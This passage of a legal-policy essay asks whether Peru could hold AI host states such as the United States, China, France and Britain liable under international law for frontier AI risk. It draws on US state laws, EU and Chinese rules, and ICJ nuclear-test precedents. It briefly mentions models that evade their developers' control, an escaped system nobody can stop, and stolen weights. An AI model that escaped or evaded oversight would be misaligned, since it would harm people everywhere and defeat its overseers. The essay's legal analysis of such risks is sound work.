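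Under the reasoning of the seabed opinion, private promises cannot replace laws that the state enforces. The United States could answer that the Accord is a first step and only ten weeks old. It could add that the Accord is public, so outsiders can at least see whether the companies have hired their auditors.

### Subpoenas from the trade commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has legal powers that the White House scheme lacks. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

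The FTC's inquiry matters for Peru in two ways. First, whatever the FTC obtains becomes the US government's knowledge, including material that the companies removed from their public reports. Second, a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can punish. The FTC might therefore be able to enforce parts of the Accord, even though the Accord has no penalties. Its powers also cover deceptive or unfair conduct inside the United States that injures people abroad.

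However, the agency cannot do what the International Law Commission's 2001 articles expect of a regulator. Its powers to examine unfair or deceptive practices let it act after a company has misled or injured somebody, but companies do not need its permission before a dangerous training run. Its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, not specialists in testing models for dangerous abilities.

### California and New York fill part of the gap

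The laws of individual US states also count as American conduct. The most important is California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, because most of the leading American firms are based there. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger firms must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

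The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition specifically includes help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. It isn't limited to victims in California or the United States, so a firm that assessed only the danger to Americans would be reading it too narrowly.

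Enforcement is weaker. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The firms write their own frameworks, and the state has no power to reject one as too lax or to stop a model. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework Anthropic uses alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

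California's rule on reporting accidents also has a large gap. Firms must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a virus, the company would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, unless the theft met another part of the definition. The four Claude break-ins would probably not have counted either. By contrast, the 2001 articles require a state to warn other countries as soon as it learns of an emergency.

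New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the incident reporting window to about 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state's law requires anyone to notify foreign governments of incidents. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients.

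Congress could strengthen or weaken this record. A bipartisan draft bill from June, which GCSP describes, would regulate models above a similar computing threshold. A leaked draft from Anthropic would replace much state law with federal rules, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker ones, it would remove the best evidence the United States could cite in its defence.

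### How a tribunal might judge the American record

The United States would first argue that the risk is uncertain. It could point out that METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from current models was low. This is a good reason not to ban frontier training now, but the government should still find out more, including whether Anthropic's methods work, because METR doubted that they would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

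It would then point to the technology's benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth. International law lets a state weigh those benefits, but they are mostly a reason against measures that would stop or slow the work. Sending an inspector to visit a company or check whether its filters are running imposes almost no burden by comparison. The companies' agreement to hire auditors within a month suggests that they don't consider outside checks ruinous.

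Competition with rivals is an even weaker reason for a government to leave safeguards unchecked, because each state answers for its own conduct and checking safeguards need not slow firms much. The argument is that if American firms slowed down, Chinese firms might catch up, and Peru would be no safer. A government has a stronger case if it can show that it has tried to get its rival to act too. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

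The United States' best defence is that reasonable governments disagree about the means of preventing harm. A court would consider all US measures together, including California's law, the subpoenas, the testing scheme and the Accord. American lawyers could argue that AI changes every few months, too fast for any statute to keep up, and that voluntary testing gives officials a closer view of the models than a hostile licensing system would. They could also say that the administration responded quickly to the summer's incidents. The court would take these arguments seriously but would still decide for itself whether the chosen means were good enough.

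Some gaps would probably survive that defence:

- **Nobody outside the company has to check the safeguards.** Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some users for 11 months, and no law made an outsider look. The Accord may fix this, but a firm could abandon it tomorrow without penalty.
- **No federal rule covers training and internal use.** Officials may get 30 days with a model before the public does, but the company may have been using it for months by then. California receives summaries of firms' assessments but cannot order a better one.
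- **Stolen weights may go unreported.** After the hacking incidents, a government that didn't require companies to report a theft promptly would find it hard to call this a choice between reasonable methods.
- **Other states learn only what the companies or the White House publish.** The government does publish some assessments. On December 3, for example, it repeated its view that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But Peru has no channel of its own. This gap is a breach only if the duty to notify applies beyond the environment, which the United States would contest.

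Other complaints would probably fail. On the present evidence, international law does not require a ban or a pause. Using private auditors is not careless in itself, as long as a public authority judges the result. Redactions that keep secrets from rivals are acceptable if the government can see the originals.

Benton also notes that companies that agreed to slow down would currently risk prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together. A government whose law discourages such agreements cannot convincingly blame competition for its firms' haste. It could easily fix this with a narrow exemption for safety agreements.

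### China: strong powers, aimed mostly at other dangers

Chinese official bodies have described the danger themselves. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025. It lists loss of human control and help with biological and other weapons among the risks. GCSP reports that the framework has a separate tier for the most advanced systems, set near California's computing threshold. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have also written a framework that calls for testing a model's most dangerous abilities before release. China would therefore find it very hard to deny knowing of the general risk. Peru would find it harder to prove what Chinese officials knew about a particular model, because little of what they learn reaches the public.

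None of these frameworks is a statute. China's main binding rules are the 2023 measures on generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads their enforcement. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service it offers the public could influence public opinion. Regulators can order the company to correct violations or suspend the service. These rules are closer to a licensing system than anything in American federal law.

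But the official standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, and most of them concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or personal rights. A model could pass the assessments and still be able to guide an amateur through making a virus. The measures also exclude firms that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover purely internal use. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to improving the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't specify what developers must do about catastrophic ones.

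Like Iran in the embassy case, China would have trouble claiming that it lacks the means to act, because a government that can hold back a chatbot over its political answers can also do so over its answers about pathogens. If China acts only on the political answers, it does so because of its priorities.

China's best defence is that American models usually acquire dangerous abilities first, because American firms lead, and that binding standards can follow once experts agree on tests. This would excuse some delay in writing detailed rules. It would not work for models that Chinese firms release for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them. The gap most likely to count as a lack of care is the failure to require a test for biological misuse before such a release. Leaving the details to standards committees, or setting a different threshold from California's, would not count as a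 lack of care.

China's frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, and separate rules already require network operators to report major cyber incidents within hours. Both kinds of report go to Chinese officials. If China's protocol with the United States comes into operation, it will help the two governments warn each other, but a third state such as Peru would have to ask to be included.

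### The European Union: binding rules, new powers

The European Union (EU) is not a state, so Peru could not sue it before the ICJ. A claim over a French developer such as Mistral would be against France, which would cite the EU's AI Act in its defence. The Act is the strongest binding law of the four.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2, 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

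The Commission has had the power to punish violations since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's penalty for a single violation.

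Because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell in Europe, the EU's rules already require them to produce these assessments. The United States could therefore hardly tell a tribunal that such assessments are impossible or would destroy the industry. It could still argue that the rules slow Europe's progress and that a different balance is reasonable.

The EU AI Act has gaps too. It applies to models that companies put on the European market and excludes research and testing before that point, so a company that trained a dangerous model in France purely for its own use could argue that the Act does not apply. The Act also covers only risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A firm could in theory ignore a danger confined to Peru, though an engineered virus would probably spread further.

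The Act does not oblige the Commission to warn countries outside the EU. It lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it, so Peru could seek such an agreement. If the Commission learned from an incident report that a model was endangering people in Peru and said nothing, a claim against the host state would be much stronger than a complaint about the Act's wording.

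France would have a good defence overall, because its firms work under binding rules, a regulator can inspect them, and the penalties are large. The EU's powers are four months old, so a tribunal could not yet say much about how vigilantly the EU uses them. The defence would look much weaker if the Commission had still not examined any of the most capable models after several years.

### The United Kingdom: close testing without legal powers

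Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, and the British government probably knows as much about frontier models as any government except that of the United States. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests models from the leading American companies. In 2026, according to Anthropic, it reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Britain could not deny knowing what the institute's staff saw.

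The institute works with the companies by agreement and cannot compel them to hand over a model or delay a release. In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. American and European rules cover some of DeepMind's work, because Google signed the Accord and sells its models in the EU, but they give British officials no power over what DeepMind trains in London.

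The weakest part of Britain's record would be its reliance on voluntary cooperation. If the government found a dangerous ability in a London company's model and could only ask the company to be careful, it would be relying on an excuse the tribunal rejected in the Alabama case, that British law gave it too little power to act. It would have a defence while the companies cooperated, because a voluntary system that works prevents harm as well as a legal one does. The defence would fail the first time a company refused a reasonable request and the government could not compel it.

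Britain does better at informing other countries. The institute publishes research and incident reports, which any government can read. Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which had advisers from about 30 countries and published its first edition in January 2025. Such publications would do much to meet a duty like Albania's, to warn of a danger the state already knows about. An urgent discovery, such as an easy way to get a widely used model to explain how to make a virus, would need a private warning instead, since publishing it would help criminals.

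Britain's testing makes it easier for Peru to prove what Britain knew, but under the ICJ's 2025 standard the testing would also count as part of the care Britain owed.

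## The nuclear cases: who can bring a claim over a risk that has not materialised

Before a court could judge how the United States or Britain supervises its AI firms, Peru would have to persuade it to hear the case. The nearest precedents are lawsuits over nuclear weapons. Like frontier AI, these weapons could kill people in every country, and a few governments decide how much of that risk everyone else runs. States have brought such cases to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) since 1973, and the Court has never found that any country's weapons or tests broke the law.

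### A promise that ended the case

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued over the fallout. Australia asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful and to order that France "shall not carry out any further such tests" (International Court of Justice, 1974). France did not appear. In June 1973 the Court told France that, while the cases continued, it should avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country. France began a new series of tests a month later.

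In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would finish its atmospheric tests that year. The International Court of Justice held that these statements legally bound France. By nine votes to six, it decided that Australia's claim "no longer had any object" (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974). It therefore never decided whether the tests had been lawful. Four of the dissenters objected that Australia had asked for a ruling on the law as well as an end to the tests.

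The Court said that Australia and New Zealand could return to it if France broke its promise. In 1995 France announced a series of underground tests, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, arguing that France first had to assess the environmental effects. The Court refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

A host state that feared losing an AI case could end it in the same way. This might suit Peru, because a binding promise to assess every large training run would give it much of what it wants. But New Zealand's failure in 1995 shows that the wording matters. For example, a promise to test models before release would not cover a company's internal use of them. The government must also intend to be legally bound. President Trump called the September 2026 Accord with AI companies "morally binding", which suggests that he did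 not intend it to be legally binding.

### What the 1996 opinion settled

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court confirmed the no-harm rule as part of international law on the environment, so states no longer had to rely on a treaty or the Trail award to invoke it. The Court also held that the existing law of war applies to all weapons, whatever their technology. Writers at Just Security extend the point to AI, arguing that most international rules are general enough to cover new inventions.

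The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the President's casting vote decided it. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but could not say whether it would do so if a state were acting in extreme self-defense with its survival at stake.

A host state might argue that falling behind a rival in AI would also threaten its survival. The opinion gives that argument little support, because the passage concerns a country under attack, not one worried about competitors. It does suggest that Peru should avoid asking whether building superintelligence is ever lawful, because judges who could not agree about weapons that had already destroyed two cities would probably find that question even harder.

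### The Marshall Islands lose by one vote

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith, a duty that the 1996 opinion had recognized. According to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), the government wanted a declaration that the states were in breach and an order to comply within a year. It did not seek compensation. If Peru sued before an AI disaster, its claim would look much the same.

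Six of the nine cases never started because, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains, China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction and none agreed to be sued.

In October 2016 the Court dismissed the other three cases, against Britain, India and Pakistan, because the parties had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its claims. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham decided it with his casting vote, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports.

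The Court held that a dispute exists only if the defendant knew, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant positively opposed its views. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico, which Britain did not attend, that the nuclear states were failing in their legal obligations. The Court found the statement too general because it did not identify what Britain had done wrong.

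Alvarez-Jimenez, a law professor, wrote that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States" and linked the decision to its refusal to rule on the French tests in 1974. The Court did decline to rule both times, but this does not prove that the judges were protecting powerful countries. For Peru, the lack of a dispute is the easiest obstacle to avoid.

### Which host states Peru could sue

The ICJ can decide a case only if both states consent, as Canada did before the arbitrators heard the Trail smelter dispute. Some states, such as Peru in 2003, have consented in advance by filing a declaration that accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. A declaration applies only to disputes with other states that have filed one, and each state can attach exceptions to its own.

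| Host state | Has it accepted the Court's general jurisdiction? | Could Peru sue it over AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No. It withdrew its acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it. | Only if it agreed |
| China | No. The People's Republic has never accepted it. | Only if it agreed |
| France | No. It withdrew its acceptance in 1974, during the Nuclear Tests cases. | Only if it agreed, as it has in at least two other cases |
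| United Kingdom | Yes, except for disputes with present or former Commonwealth members and some others. It also requires six months' written notice. | Yes |
| Germany | Yes, except for disputes over military deployments abroad or military use of its territory | Yes, if the AI was civilian |
| Norway, as host of a foreign firm's data center | Yes, with special terms for disputes about the sea | Yes |

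Britain tightened its terms after the Marshall Islands case. Its 2017 declaration excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognizes as nuclear powers also consent. It could exclude disputes about AI just as easily, and it has reserved the right to change its terms with immediate effect. Britain could therefore add that exclusion during the six months' notice that Peru must give before bringing a claim.

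A state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction can still dispute whether it covers a particular case. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss, for lack of jurisdiction, Nicaragua's claim that German support for Israel had facilitated genocide in Gaza, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

If a Californian company trained its model in Norway, Peru could sue Norway without American consent, provided its claim did not depend on the conduct of the United States. The Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the rights or duties of an absent state, a principle it established in 1954 in a case about gold that Britain later held back from Albania. Peru should therefore complain only that Norway licensed the data center without assessing the risk, and not allege any wrongdoing by the United States.

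Some treaties let their members sue one another at the ICJ, but the obvious treaties to try don't help here. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, complaints go to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. Both countries have opted out of the clause in the Genocide Convention that gives the Court jurisdiction.

### What a protest note should say

The Marshall Islands could have solved its problem by sending a letter before it sued, as The Gambia did in 2019. In a diplomatic note, The Gambia accused Myanmar of breaching the Genocide Convention by persecuting the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia sued a month later. In 2022 the Court held that a dispute existed. Because the accusations were so serious and Myanmar already knew of them, its silence counted as a rejection.

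If Peru wanted to sue Britain over a model trained in London, its note should:

- go directly to the British government, with proof of delivery;
- name the company and the model, and describe what the government failed to do, such as letting staff use the model without an assessment of the danger abroad;
- name each duty it accuses Britain of breaching, since the ICJ treats the duty to assess and the duty to prevent harm separately;
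- attach the evidence, which would also make it hard for Britain to deny knowing of the danger;
- ask for particular steps by a particular date;
- warn that Peru will go to the Court if the two governments cannot settle the matter, and then allow the six months that Britain's declaration requires.

A speech urging all AI powers to act responsibly would not be enough. Peru also could not fix a vague note after filing its case, because the Court generally looks at the position on the filing date.

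### Who may complain about a risk to everyone

If a stolen AI model shut down Peru's power grid, Peru would clearly be the injured state. Before any harm occurs, though, a host state could argue that the danger threatens Peru no more than any other country, so Peru has no special right to bring a claim.

Any state may complain of a breach of an obligation erga omnes, a duty owed to the international community as a whole, even if the breach has not injured it. The ICJ recognized such obligations in 1970, giving the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples. *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, Asada's proposal to the International Law Commission (ILC), traces how the Court came to let uninjured states sue. In 2012 it let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Chad's former dictator under the Convention against Torture. In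 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar, although Bangladesh had taken in most of the refugees from Myanmar. In both cases the duties came from treaties that the two sides had joined.

The 2025 climate opinion matters more for AI because it applied the idea of erga omnes duties, which are owed to the international community as a whole, to customary law. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* reports that the Court treated the duties to prevent significant harm to the climate system and to cooperate to that end as erga omnes. Peru could argue that a duty to prevent human extinction is at least as important to everyone as a duty to protect the climate.

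The United States would answer that a state cannot owe a duty to all states unless the duty exists, and that no court has extended the duty of prevention to AI. It could add that the most familiar erga omnes duties forbid acts that nearly every government condemns, and that training a model is not such an act. Asada lists the criteria for identifying these duties among the questions that remain open. On July 30, 2026, the International Law Commission (2026) took up the topic and put him in charge of it, but it may not give an answer for many years.

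Peru's argument is strongest for dangers that could reach every country, such as an engineered pandemic or an escaped system that nobody can stop. A dispute over an attack that threatened only Peru's banks would look like an ordinary one between Peru and one other state, so Chile probably could not sue over it.

A state with the right to bring a claim still needs the Court to have jurisdiction. In 1995 the Court accepted that the East Timorese people's right to self-determination was a right erga omnes, but it refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia because it would first have had to rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which was not a party to the case. In 2006 it rejected the Democratic Republic of the Congo's genocide claim against Rwanda because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction. The Court would therefore be unable to hear a claim against the United States or China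 without that state's consent, however important the duty.

### Orders before and after a disaster

The river dispute between Argentina and Uruguay took four years. If a host state's firms had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one before the judgment in a case that long would be about 3.9%. Peru would therefore want provisional measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights while a case continues. The Court can issue these quickly. It issued its order against France six weeks after Australia filed its case, and in 1999, within a day of Germany's request, it ordered the United States to try to stop the Arizona execution. Arizona carried out the execution anyway, and in 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding.

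To get an interim order, Peru would have to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are at least plausible, and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the judgment. In 1973 it was enough that the evidence did not exclude irreparable damage from fallout. More recent decisions are stricter. In 2006 the Court refused to halt construction of Uruguay's pulp mills because Argentina had not shown that building them posed an imminent threat.

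A request based on a forecast that AI may become uncontrollable in a few years would probably fail the modern test. A request about a particular model would be stronger if tests had already shown that the model could guide an amateur through making a virus, and the company was about to release it for anyone to download. The harm could be irreparable because nobody can recall downloaded copies, and a release date next month would make the request urgent. The Court would more readily order the government to have the model assessed before release and report back than order an end to all frontier training.

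In the final judgment, Peru would need to prove damage only if it sought compensation. Uninjured states can also ask for a continuing breach to stop, but it is less clear whether they can claim compensation on behalf of an injured state. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) lists that question as open. If a disaster left Peru without a working government, the answer could decide whether any other state could claim compensation for its people.

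### Acting without a court

Peru could also retaliate with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending part of its trade agreement with the United States and restricting American AI services. It would first have to call on the United States to comply and offer to negotiate. Its measures would have to be peaceful, proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it would have to stop them once the breach ended. Only an injured state clearly has this right, so Peru's position would be weak while the danger remained a risk to everyone. If a tribunal later found that the United States had taken proper care, Peru itself would have broken the law. As the smaller economy, Peru would also probably lose more from a trade dispute.

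### Asking the Court for an opinion on AI

The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The host state does not have to consent, and no state can veto the request. The request on nuclear weapons passed in 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France voting against it. The climate request of 2023 had more than 130 sponsors and passed without a vote. According to International Intrigue, the United States and China neither sponsored nor opposed it.

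Other UN bodies have less freedom to ask the Court questions. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because their legality was outside the organization's work. The Court might refuse a WHO question about AI-designed viruses for the same reason, so the Assembly is the safer route.

No government appears to have proposed that the General Assembly ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI. Legal scholars have suggested that the Court will eventually need to rule on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.

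The political conditions are mixed. That same month, Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, while Secretary-General António Guterres called for more oversight (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The United States would very likely vote against a request. But only seven other countries, not including China, joined it in opposing the May 2026 resolution on the climate opinion (United Nations University, *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, 2024, updated 2026).

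A good request for an advisory opinion would ask about duties that the Court has already defined. The Assembly might ask whether the duty to prevent significant harm covers non-environmental harm from AI, and whether a state must assess a frontier model before a firm trains it or uses it internally. It should ask about all states, so that the United States could not complain that Peru was using the Assembly to get around the US refusal to be sued.

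Even a carefully worded request may not get a full answer. According to Papadaki (2026), the Court treated the part of the climate question about rising seas threatening states' existence as a matter for other rules. Judge Yusuf objected that his colleagues were rewriting the question, because the Assembly had wanted to know what follows when some states harm more vulnerable ones. The lack of agreed science on AI could also make the judges cautious, although the UN's scientific panel, as Borenstein describes it, warned in September 2026 of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

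An advisory opinion on AI would not bind anyone, but it could still affect national law. Within a year of the climate opinion, courts in France and Canada were citing it, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026). A European regulator could use an opinion on AI to defend a strict rule, though a Californian judge might be less receptive to it.

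The Court took a little over two years to give its climate opinion and 19 months to give its nuclear one. At that pace, it would answer a request made in early 2027 in late 2028 or 2029, after several more generations of models. The Court can move faster, as it did in 2004, when it gave its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory in seven months.

Asking the judges also carries a risk. If they answered that the duty of prevention covers only environmental harm, host states would cite that answer, and Peru would lose the argument it can still make today that the duty covers other kinds of harm.
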